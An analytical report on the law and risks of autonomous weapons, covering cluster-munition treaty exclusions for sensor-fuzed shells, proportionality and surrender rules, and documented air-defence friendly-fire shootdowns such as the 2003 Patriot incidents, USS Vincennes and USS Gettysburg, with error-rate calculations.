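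In *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, Ukraine's Molfar Intelligence Institute (2026) cites Ukrainian intelligence reports of Russian drones and cruise missiles that can search for and choose their own targets. It also found Russian patents for automatically recognizing military vehicles. Patents show what engineers have worked on, but not that a weapon works or that an army has it.

Drones that hunt vehicles exist but are probably still uncommon, though that may change. In Asia Times' *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026), the weapons expert Amy McAuliffe says a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones is plausible within a few years. She worries that the incentive to use them will displace human decisions about proportionate force.

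### Why the cluster-munition treaty leaves the shells out

A cluster munition scatters smaller explosives, and in ordinary technical usage SMArt and BONUS both qualify. The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of these weapons. But Article 2(2)(c) removes a munition from the definition if it has all of the following characteristics:

- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
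- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic mechanism that destroys it.
- Each has an electronic feature that deactivates it, such as a battery that runs out.

The article gives the purpose as "to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". The French F.1 shell had both problems. According to *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009), it spread 63 bomblets of 244 grams each over 10,000 to 18,000 square metres, and France withdrew it on signing the treaty. A SMArt submunition searches a larger area but strikes only one point in it. On unexploded submunitions, a commentary published by the United Nations compares the practical effect of a cluster strike to strewing a field with mines.

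Negotiators required a munition to meet every condition so that the exclusion would stay narrow. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' negotiating record from Dublin shows support for Norway's proposal to combine the conditions and include weight, because this would limit and define the exemptions more accurately. Spain said the aim was to set criteria by which a munition "would not cause unacceptable harm to civilians". *Cluster munitions*, a text from a non-proliferation course, explains that some sensor-fuzed weapons, including the American CBU-97, failed this combined test and were therefore banned too. The CBU-105 is the same bomb with a guidance kit.

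Jenzen-Jones applied the test to several weapons:

| Munition | Submunitions | Weight of each | Cluster munition under the treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMArt 155 (Germany) | 2 | 6–7 kg | No |
| BONUS (Sweden and France) | 2 | 6.5 kg | No |
| SADARM (United States) | 2 | 13.6 kg | No |
| CBU-105 (United States) | 40 | 3.4 kg | Yes |
| RBK-500 SPBE-D (Russia) | 15 | 17.3 kg | Yes |
| 9M55K1 rocket (Russia) | 5, the same type as in the RBK-500 | 17.3 kg | No |

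The answer for the Russian rocket is less certain than it appears in the table, because Jenzen-Jones could not confirm that its submunitions have the required deactivating feature.

Critics object mainly to the limits on number and weight. Jenzen-Jones quotes one critic who argued that neither limit can be shown to prevent area effects or reduce the danger from duds. The treaty bans the CBU-105, even though it meets the other three conditions and is the most precisely delivered of the weapons Jenzen-Jones examined in detail. The treaty would also ban an aerial bomb carrying ten BONUS submunitions, but it allows gunners to fire the same ten from five shells. The Heritage Foundation's *The United States Should Not Join the Convention on Cluster Munitions* objected that the treaty would ban some of America's most advanced weapons.

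The limits are crude but have a purpose. A cap on the number of submunitions restricts how many mistaken strikes or duds one bomb can produce. A minimum weight stops a manufacturer from fitting cheap sensors to hundreds of tiny bomblets and describing them as smart. Both limits are easy to verify. The main alternative, a maximum failure rate such as one percent, would have depended on tests that don't reproduce combat. An American air controller who called in CBU-105s in Iraq credited them with "a zero dud rate", but Jenzen-Jones notes that evidence from real use clearly contradicts this.

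Under this treaty, a submunition can escape the ban only if it detects and engages a single target object, so autonomy counts in its favour. The object need not be military or unoccupied, and no condition requires sensors that can tell a tank from a bus. Australia could therefore support the treaty and keep its SMArt shells, as Wikipedia's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* reports. The exclusion establishes that these shells don't behave like the F.1, but it doesn't address who dies in the vehicles they hit.

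### Whose deaths count

That question falls under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine are parties to it. The United States is not a party, but it accepts a rule of proportionality as customary law.

Article 51 forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 turns this into duties for the people who plan or decide on an attack. They must:

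- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective;
- take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, to avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it;
- refrain from launching an attack that they should expect to cause excessive civilian harm;
- cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive;
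- warn civilians in advance if the attack may affect them, unless circumstances do not permit.

Soldiers don't appear in this calculation. The death of a tank's crew is neither incidental nor a cost to weigh, and in practice it is part of the military advantage. The difficult cases concern people who are in or near a military vehicle without being ordinary soldiers:

| Person | Counts as civilian harm? |
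|---|---|
| Enemy soldier driving a supply truck | No |
| Pedestrian, or a family in the next car | Yes |
| Civilian contractor driving an army fuel tanker far from the front | Yes on most views; some lawyers would give the death less weight because the driver accepted the risk |
| Civilian delivering shells to a gun in action | Usually not, because this is taking a direct part in the fighting |
| Civilian whom soldiers force to ride along as a shield | Yes on most views |
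| Civilian who volunteers as a shield | Disputed |
| Wounded soldier, prisoner of war or military medic aboard | Disputed |

Civilian contractors who drive for an army are the most common problem for a truck-hunting weapon. A fuel tanker is a lawful target while the army uses it, but its driver is still a civilian, and Article 51 does not exclude civilians inside a military objective. The argument that drivers accept the risk is a weak reading of the text, and weaker still for a driver whom an occupying army has forced to work. Even on the majority view, though, one driver's death will rarely make destroying a full tanker disproportionate.

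The last row depends on how literally one reads the treaty. Article 51 protects civilians, and captured or wounded soldiers are not civilians. The ICRC and others argue that it would be odd to ignore them, since no one may attack them directly. Opponents reply that the drafters wrote "civilian" and protected wounded soldiers through separate rules.

The sensors on SMArt, BONUS and Harpy could not settle any of these cases. A truck's shape and engine heat are the same whether a soldier or a contractor is driving. Whoever launches the weapon must therefore estimate beforehand how many such people will be aboard.

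### What "excessive" means, and who decides

No treaty gives a ratio for deciding when civilian harm is "excessive" compared with military advantage. The two have no common unit, as when the lives of a family are weighed against the delay of an ammunition delivery. Many civilian deaths may be lawful if the advantage is great enough, and a single one may be unlawful if the attacker gains almost nothing. The advantage must be concrete and direct, so a vague hope of demoralising the enemy doesn't count.

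The people who plan or order the attack judge this before it happens, from the information they have or could reasonably obtain. A court reviewing the decision later must assess it from their position. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used the standard of a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances. The outcome of an attack therefore does not alone determine whether a commander is guilty. The statute of the International Criminal Court sets a higher bar for conviction, requiring that the expected harm was "clearly" excessive.

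Britain, Germany and several other states declared when they joined the protocol that they would assess the advantage of an attack as a whole, not of its isolated parts. This is sensible for a bombing raid whose parts depend on one another, but more troubling for autonomous weapons. A commander could treat 50 drones searching a region for a day as one attack and weigh all the civilian deaths against the destruction of an army's supply system. The attack could then satisfy the proportionality rule without any individual strike having to be justifiable.

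Article 51 partly answers this by separately forbidding attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective and attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at one. Using a drone that strikes buses and army trucks alike in mixed traffic breaks that rule, regardless of the total harm.

Article 57 also requires the attacker to take feasible steps to reduce expected civilian harm, even when that harm isn't excessive and so passes the proportionality test. If a pilot could check each truck through a working video link, the attacker would need a good reason to launch a drone without one. Occasionally the autonomous weapon is the better way to meet this duty. Two officers whose unit used SADARM in Iraq wrote that commanders asked for it instead of massed artillery to destroy stationary vehicles. A few slugs aimed at tanks will usually endanger a neighbourhood less than a barrage would.

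### Judging an attack before anyone knows the target

A pilot who attacks a truck can look at it and the road around it. Someone who launches a drone that searches for trucks has to judge every strike it might make in advance, as the ICRC insists, without knowing which truck it might hit, where, or exactly when in the next hour.

That is workable for a shell. If a scout reports ten tanks in a field and no civilians nearby, the facts behind the judgement will have changed little by the time the shell strikes. The shell searches only a small area, and a BONUS submunition finishes searching within four seconds.

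A long search breaks this connection. The road may be empty at noon, and half an hour later a ceasefire at the next checkpoint may release several hundred cars. The military advantage also changes. A truck carrying shells towards a battle matters less once the battle is over, and not at all if its crew has abandoned it. A commander with good information could still estimate hourly traffic from past observation, but the estimate would be least reliable when civilians were fleeing, which is also when a mistake would kill the most people.

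The duty to cancel or suspend an attack depends on somebody finding out that circumstances have changed. But if the drone has no link, the commander may see through another drone's camera that refugees are entering the search area and have no way to stop the attack. The commander arguably breaks no duty at that point, because suspending the attack is impossible, but responsibility is better placed on the earlier decision to use a weapon that can't be recalled. Whoever makes that decision gives up a safeguard, and should be able to show at launch that the safeguard wouldn't be needed.

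Programming can make up for part of this loss. A designer could make a drone abandon its search when the camera shows more than a few vehicles that don't match its target profile, or people within a set distance of the truck. But this would replace a judgement about excessive harm with a count. The software would have no information about the military value of the truck's cargo at the time of the attack, so a person would have to fix the acceptable number in advance. Such a limit could still be a useful precaution, provided the user sets it low.

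### Crews who surrender or are wounded

The proportionality rule does not protect soldiers, but some other rules do. Article 41 forbids targeting anyone who is recognised, or in the circumstances should be recognised, as *hors de combat* (out of the fight). This covers anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender or is too badly wounded to defend themselves, provided they do nothing hostile and don't try to escape.

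Climbing out of a burning tank does not by itself protect a crew from attack. The protocol protects aircrew who parachute from an aircraft in distress, but it has no equivalent rule for vehicle crews, so the enemy may lawfully shoot a crew that is running back to its own lines. The crew has to show that it is surrendering, and it cannot show this to a submunition that scans for heat and shape for four seconds.

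Ordinary artillery doesn't give the crew a way to surrender either. Armies have long fired shells at soldiers they could not see, and Article 41 hasn't made that illegal, because a gunner 30 kilometres away cannot recognise a surrender. SMArt and BONUS are no worse than other shells in this respect, though a defender of truck-hunting drones could make the same argument.

It works less well for the drones, because they carry cameras. Russian soldiers have surrendered to piloted Ukrainian drones by signalling to the pilot. When software replaces the pilot, the camera may still record a soldier's raised hands, but nobody is there to recognise them, which makes the phrase "should be recognised" hard to apply. On a strict reading, the phrase refers to what the people involved could have noticed, and they noticed nothing. On a more demanding reading, an army can't escape the duty by removing the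 pilot if a working link would have let it keep one. The second reading fits the rule's purpose better, though it goes beyond the text.

A tank that has just been hit stays hot and keeps roughly the same shape, so another submunition may fire at it while wounded crew are still inside. Armies also use armoured vehicles as ambulances, which the law protects when they carry medical markings. Heat sensors, radar and a laser that measures shape probably can't detect a red cross painted on the hull, but a camera could if its software had been trained to look for one.

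The proportionality rule weighs only harm to civilians, so it doesn't count these failures, whose victims are soldiers. An attack can satisfy the rule and still kill soldiers whom the law protects. This gap is largest for the crews of supply trucks, who have little armour and few weapons and may be more willing than tank crews to surrender.

### Ten drones over a supply road

Traffic can greatly affect which vehicles these weapons hit. Suppose a commander sends ten truck-hunting drones to search ten kilometres of road for an hour. Each drone examines vehicles in random order and crashes into the first one that matches its profile of an army truck. During that hour, 40 army trucks use the road.

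The software recognises 90 percent of the army trucks it examines and mistakes 10 percent of civilian vehicles for army trucks. An army truck carries two soldiers, a civilian vehicle carries three people, and a hit kills half the occupants on average. For simplicity, the example assumes that every drone finds a match, traffic stays the same after each strike, and nobody outside the vehicles dies. The 10 percent error rate is invented. It is similar to the share of false alarms in the BONUS test, but that test counted errors per submunition, not per civilian vehicle.

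Let *C* be the number of civilian vehicles on the road. The number that look like targets is 0.1 × *C*, and the number of army trucks that look like targets is 0.9 × 40 = 36. The share of strikes that hit civilian vehicles is therefore:

0.1*C* ÷ (0.1*C* + 36)

Each strike on an army truck kills one soldier on average, and each strike on a civilian vehicle kills 1.5 civilians.

| Civilian vehicles in the hour | Strikes on army trucks | Strikes on civilian vehicles | Soldiers killed | Civilians killed |
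|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 40 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1.5 |
| 360 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 1,440 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 12 |

The software is 90 percent accurate in every row. With one civilian vehicle for each army truck, nine strikes out of ten are correct. With 1,440 civilian vehicles, or one every two and a half seconds, most strikes are mistakes, because 10 percent of the civilian vehicles is more than 90 percent of the army trucks. A commander can therefore predict very little about what will happen on a particular road from the advertised accuracy alone.

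If the trucks are carrying shells to a battle, many commanders would accept an expected 1.5 civilian deaths to destroy nine trucks, and a court would probably not call that excessive. Twelve deaths for two trucks would be excessive on almost any view, and a weapon that hits civilians eight times out of ten is probably also indiscriminate. Reasonable people could disagree about the row with 360 vehicles. But if a commander launches the drones expecting 40 vehicles and a checkpoint opens, there may be 360, and the expected civilian deaths would rise fivefold without anyone making a new decision.

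The actual toll could also differ widely from the average of 1.5. With 40 civilian vehicles on the road, the drones have about a one in three chance of hitting none of them and about a one in four chance of hitting two or more. If they hit a bus, the toll could be far above the average, and the commander has to consider that possibility too.

Suppose an operator watches the video and stops nine out of ten mistaken attacks, sending each drone back to its search. This cuts the effective error rate to 1 percent. With 40 civilian vehicles, expected civilian deaths fall from 1.5 to less than 0.2. If the link works and the operator has time, Article 57 gives the commander a strong reason to require this check, even if 1.5 expected deaths would not have been excessive.

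With 360 civilian vehicles, the same check cuts expected civilian deaths from 7.5 to about 1.4 but raises expected soldier deaths from five to about nine, because drones that no longer hit cars go on to hit trucks. Better recognition software would have the same effect. Improving a counter-materiel weapon can therefore make it much safer for civilians but deadlier for the people inside its intended targets.

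The number of deaths legally counted as civilian can also change even if the same weapons hit the same trucks and kill the same number of people. If one army truck in ten has a hired civilian in one of its two seats, about 0.45 of the nine deaths in the row with 40 civilian vehicles move from the soldiers' column to the civilians'.

Under these assumptions, an attack on the empty road raises no proportionality problem because no civilians are there to be harmed. The drones also kill the most soldiers there. Those deaths may be entirely lawful, but an attack being proportionate is no reason to call the weapon non-lethal.

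## Air defences that shot down the wrong aircraft

Surface-to-air missiles have killed hundreds of people in aircraft that the crews firing them had mistaken for something else, whereas a drone that hunts trucks mostly kills people in the kind of vehicle it is designed to hit. The best-documented cases come from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence system, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard the two aircraft. In both cases the system had indicated an incoming missile, which would have had no crew.

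### Patriot's two modes

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control van, where soldiers watch symbols for the objects the radar is tracking. The computer classifies each object by its flight path and other characteristics. It also sends a coded radio query, which a transponder on a friendly aircraft should answer. This exchange is called identification friend or foe, or IFF. A missing reply is ambiguous, because neither a missile nor a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder will answer.

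*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how a Patriot battery fires. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist who led the US Army's study of Patriot crews after the 2003 shootdowns. In semi-automatic mode, the battery does not fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, although the operator can still abort the missile in flight. A battery in automatic mode is therefore an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

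One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. That job involved few ambiguous objects and a very high tolerance for risk. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the air is more crowded. When the Army fielded it in 1984, the Army advised crews not to use the automatic mode.

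That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when Patriot had to engage Iraqi ballistic missiles too quickly for people to handle each step. Crews switched to automatic mode, and the Army came home very confident in the system. Hawley heard anecdotes of near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about this use of Patriot, but the Army then reduced its crews' training and experience.

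### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second aircraft had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator instantly. It was the only aircraft the RAF lost in the war.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared, indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming directly towards them. An IFF (identification friend or foe) query got no response. The track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, so they fired.

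The British Board of Inquiry found a long list of contributory factors, including these:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered the many types available worldwide and not just the ones Iraq was likely to have. A Tornado descending towards its base met them.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. It had passed a check on the ground, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission.
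- The battery could query the encrypted IFF code but did not have the simpler codes that all coalition aircraft also used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio, and they lacked a wide picture of the airspace.
- The Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training did not concentrate on recognising false alarms.
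- The officers who planned the return routes had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

The first of these is the usual cost of a broad target profile.

The Board also lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" as a factor. "Autonomous" here means that the battery was working without a proper connection to its headquarters, not that the computer decided to fire. According to the Board's summary, which doesn't give the mode, the crew launched the missile and had about a minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the decision time at less than ten seconds. The two figures may start from different moments, such as when the track first appeared and when the crew had to act.

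How long the crew had matters because the Board thought waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. The Tornado's path was about to change, and the computer would then have reclassified it. A habit of waiting might have been enough if the crew had a minute, but if they had only ten seconds, they would have needed a better computer or a working transponder.

The American investigation put more weight on the transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the IFF failure and found that the crew had followed their procedures without negligence. The British Board agreed that a reply to the encrypted query would have prevented the shot. But transponders fail in every war, and a defence that fires on a friendly aircraft because one transponder failed has too few other safeguards. The finding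 that the crew followed their procedures is more worrying than the IFF failure.

### The Navy jet

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any battery fired. According to Hawley, they had the batteries put their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but no missile would launch until somebody returned a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April two Navy F/A-18s were passing near Karbala in central Iraq on their way back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's summary of what followed. A Patriot battery identified one of the jets as an Iraqi missile and told the air defence command centre, which labelled the flight path a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading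 for it. Each report made the operators more confident in the others. The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Hawley's account differs on the central point. He writes that electromagnetic interference had produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the director either didn't know or forgot, and the first available launcher fired by itself. The interceptor then switched on its own seeker to find the ballistic missile and found White's aircraft instead.

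The two accounts can partly be reconciled, because an order to make the launchers ready had the same effect as an order to fire. They still disagree about whether anyone decided to launch. Hawley's version explains how operators confused a jet with a much faster missile, and Central Command's summary does not. He had also studied the inquiries for the Army, but he was writing 14 years later and had opposed the automatic mode since 1992. His version is probably closer to what happened, but the public evidence isn't strong enough to be sure.

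If Hawley is right, this is the clearest known case of an air-defence system killing someone without a human deciding to fire. Commanders had added a precaution to keep people in control, and it was in force at the time.

The accounts also differ over blame. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, for failing to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair hindsight, since the director and the crews had done what the Army had taught them.

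The second battery's report should have added much less confidence than it did, because batteries with the same radar, software and training may often make the same mistake at the same moment. Agreement is stronger evidence when the observers make mistakes for unrelated reasons, since they will then rarely make the same one together.

### Two mistakes in 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, gives the figures needed to judge how often Patriot went wrong. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (single flights by one aircraft) in 30 days. Nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened areas that Patriot was defending. Patriot engaged all nine, certainly succeeding against eight and probably against the other, and none killed anyone or did any damage.

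In a 2007 study, Hawley counted 11 engagements by American Patriot units in the war. Nine were against missiles and two were against allied aircraft, so 18 percent were mistakes. Because there were so many friendly flights, the same two mistakes amount to only one per 20,500 flights.

Let *F* be the number of friendly flights and *T* the number of real threats. Let *p* be the chance that the system fires on any one friendly flight, and *d* the chance that it fires on any one threat. The share of engagements that hit the wrong target is then:

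*pF* ÷ (*pF* + *dT*)

In Iraq *F* was 41,000, *T* was 9 and *d* was effectively 1. Changing *p* gives these results:

| Chance of firing on a friendly flight | Friendly aircraft engaged | Share of all engagements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 1 in 20,500 (as in Iraq) | 2 | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.04 | 0.5% |

A system that treated 99.9 percent of friendly flights correctly would have shot at 41 of them, more than four for every Iraqi missile. Patriot's actual record was about 99.995 percent, and that still wasn't good enough. The Defense Science Board made a similar point. With about 60 batteries deployed, there may have been millions of occasions on which a battery observed a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could be expected to happen somewhere. (The U.S. Army (2004) gives a slightly smaller deployment,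 of 54 batteries.)

The rate of one in 20,500 is uncertain because it is based on only two events. If shootdowns happened at random, a 95 percent confidence interval would run from about one in 5,700 to about one in 170,000.

Testing can't easily narrow this down. If the Army wanted to keep the expected number of friendly aircraft shot down in a similar campaign to 0.1 or less, the error rate would have to be below one in 410,000 flights. To show this with 95 percent confidence from trials alone, testers would need roughly 1.2 million friendly flights without a mistake, about as many as in 30 such campaigns. Simulations can cover many more flights, but they include only the faults their programmers thought of.

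The risk of error also varies between flights. The Tornado was in danger because its transponder had failed and its descent resembled a missile's. Suppose, using invented figures, that transponders fail on 1 percent of flights and that 0.5 percent of flights look like a missile to some battery. If the two problems are independent, they coincide on one flight in 20,000, or about two flights in a campaign of 41,000. Cutting transponder failures to 0.1 percent would reduce the expected number of shootdowns to about 0.2. Repairing transponders can therefore save more lives than improving target-recognition software. If one fault defeats both safeguards, however, the two probabilities can't simply be multiplied.

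The calculation is very different in a mass attack. If 300 missiles and drones approach a base while 100 friendly aircraft are flying, an error rate of one in 1,000 would put 0.1 friendly aircraft at risk, against 300 threats. The Defense Science Board thought that Patriot's largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but not Iraq, where friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. Because the same mode can be sensible or reckless depending on the mix of threats and friendly aircraft, a commander should decide when to use it, which makes it hard to approve or reject the weapon once and for all.

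### The repairs

The US Air Force, which controls Patriot's engagements, responded to White's death by forbidding the batteries to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This solved the problem of friendly fire, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. Hawley writes that the decision "took Patriot out of the fight". Luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot defended, so nobody died as a result. Hawley reports that similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

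The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft and a proper repair of the encrypted IFF system, which had performed badly in many exercises before the war. The Board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The British inquiry led to recommendations that every aircraft test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning work for every kind of IFF failure.

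Training was a large part of the problem. The Army admitted in a briefing, reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air had weakened. The Army later taught crews to question the computer's classifications and included incidents like those of 2003 in their exercises. It also tested a larger command post to take over firing decisions from the two people in a battery's control van.

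Hawley's team took part in a test of improved software in 2006 and found that friendly-fire incidents, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". Those who requested the software's release mostly ignored these problems. In 2017 Hawley wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the test script. It is unclear how much Patriot crews have improved since then.

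Hawley doubts that more supervision alone can solve the problem. A supervisor has to stay alert for hours while nothing happens, then understand a confusing situation in seconds and overrule a machine that is nearly always right. The general who commissioned his study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are very bad at this kind of work. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever its official mode.

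### An airliner the computer tracked correctly

The deadliest American error of this kind had a different cause. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew believed the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them.

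The Aegis air-defence system on the *Vincennes* recorded an aircraft climbing at an ordinary speed for an airliner and sending a civilian transponder code. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that the equipment had worked properly and that stress and expectation had led the crew to misread its data. Once somebody had reported an F-14, others interpreted later information to fit. One operator had apparently picked up a military transponder code from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas and attributed it to the airliner.

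The captain of USS *Vincennes* had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, was following the same airliner and judged that it was not a threat. So a person could reach the right answer from the evidence, at least if they were not in a gun battle.

The way the ship's system presented data made the mistake easier to make. The ship's large displays didn't directly show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The computers had also changed the airliner's track number when two ships' data were combined, then given the old number to an American jet that was descending far away. Some later analysts think the captain asked about the old number and got an answer about the wrong aircraft. This would explain the reports of a descent, but the inquiry did not establish that it happened.

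A fully automatic system with the same data might well have spared the airliner, because a climbing aircraft with a civilian code does not closely resemble an attacking fighter. The shootdown is the strongest example in favour of giving the computer more authority. It was also an early warning about how people and automated defences work together. Human-factors researchers discussed it widely, but Hawley found no mention of it in 20 years of the Army's human-factors documents on Patriot.

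The loss of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 gives less support for automation. On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American troops in Iraq, an Iranian Tor air-defence unit shot down the Boeing 737 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran said the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile.

Iran's accident investigators reported that soldiers had failed to realign the air defence unit with north after moving it. Its directions were wrong by more than 100 degrees, so an airliner leaving Tehran's airport seemed to be approaching the city from another direction. The operator could not reach the command centre and fired without the required approval. A Canadian government team agreed that the operator had probably acted alone, but it put much of the blame on senior officials, who had kept the airspace open to airliners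 while expecting an American attack.

The crew of the *Vincennes* misread good data, whereas in Tehran a human mistake during set-up corrupted the data before anyone read them. An automatic Tor with the same misalignment would have had the same false data and might also have fired. Better judgement could still have saved the airliner, because an operator who knew the timetable of a working international airport had reason to doubt what the screen showed.

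### Other shootdowns up to 2026

Several other cases are well established, although the official findings vary greatly in quality. The table leaves out aircraft hit by guns, as well as people hurt by falling debris.

| Date and aircraft | Weapon | Deaths | Degree of automation | Cause found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 October 2001, Siberia Airlines Flight 1812 | S-200 missile, in a Ukrainian exercise over the Black Sea | 78 | People launched at a target drone; the missile's guidance led it to the airliner | Investigators blamed a stray missile; Ukraine later disputed responsibility in court |
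| 17 July 2014, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 | Russian Buk missile, over eastern Ukraine | 298 | A crew fired | Probably mistaken for a military aircraft; the crew have never testified |
| 17 September 2018, Russian Il-20 | Syrian S-200 missile | 15 | A crew fired | Syrian forces were aiming at Israeli jets; Russia blamed Israel, while Israel blamed Syria, Iran and Hezbollah |
| 27 February 2019, Indian Mi-17 helicopter | Indian SPYDER missile | 7, including one on the ground | Officers ordered the shot | Misidentification during an air clash with Pakistan, with breaches of procedure |
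| 22 December 2024, US Navy F/A-18F | SM-2 missile from USS *Gettysburg* | 0 | The captain decided to fire | Mistaken for a cruise missile; faulty IFF and data links, poor coordination, wrong decision |
| 25 December 2024, Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 | Russian air defence, reportedly a Pantsir | 38 | Not public | Russia admitted that its missiles exploded near the airliner during a drone attack |
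| 1–2 March 2026, three US F-15Es over Kuwait | Probably missiles from a Kuwaiti F/A-18 | 0 | A pilot fired, according to press reports | Officially friendly fire; no full explanation published |

The Azerbaijani airliner was flying from Baku to Grozny in southern Russia while Russian forces were defending the area against Ukrainian drones. It crossed the Caspian Sea with severe damage and crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, where 29 of the 67 people aboard survived. In October 2025 President Vladimir Putin said that two Russian missiles had exploded about ten metres from the aircraft, and mentioned both the drones and technical failures in the air defences. His statement confirms who fired, but he left out the most useful details, such as what the operators saw and what mode the system was in.

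TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* summarises the Navy's investigation. The cruiser *Gettysburg* was protecting the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea during a drone and missile attack by the Houthis, the Yemeni armed group. Its crew mistook a Super Hornet coming in to land on the carrier for an anti-ship cruise missile and fired an interceptor at it. The two aviators saw the interceptor turn towards them and ejected in time. About a minute later the ship fired at a second Super Hornet, but the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it and fell into the sea.

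The ship's IFF had been failing intermittently, and the sailors on watch didn't know it wasn't working. The data link that shares aircraft positions was unreliable too. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. The radar aircraft overhead also had problems. The *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, whose air defence it was supposed to coordinate.

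The investigators still held the captain responsible, because other information aboard should have prevented the shots. The Navy relieved the captain of command in January 2025. It also found the IFF software problem on other ships and spent more than $55 million fixing faults in Aegis. The sensor network gave little protection here because several parts failed together and nobody clearly knew which ones.

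More time might not have helped either. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the carrier group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the crew had reported a missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." News of a possible friendly-fire incident spread over the following minutes, but nobody gave orders.

All of these crews had more than the five seconds that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to guarantee, unless even the lower estimate for the Tornado is far too high. Five seconds may make a person's role more than a formality, but it is not enough time to discover that the IFF has failed.

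At least three of the aircraft hit in these cases were returning to base. The Tornado was descending towards an air base, White's F/A-18 was flying back to the *Kitty Hawk*, and the Super Hornet was about to land on its carrier. Returning aircraft fly towards the places that air defences protect, often low and at predictable times, and attacking missiles head for the same places. This is a good reason for the safe corridors that the Defense Science Board recommended, although an enemy who learns their location can send missiles along them.

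The Kuwaiti case probably wasn't a surface-to-air shootdown. In March, TWZ found the press report that a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible plausible because of the damage to one of the jets. By May, Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) reported it as fact, while Janes called it uncorroborated. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, lists four F-15Es as destroyed in the war with Iran and attributes the three in the Kuwaiti case to friendly fire, without naming a weapon.

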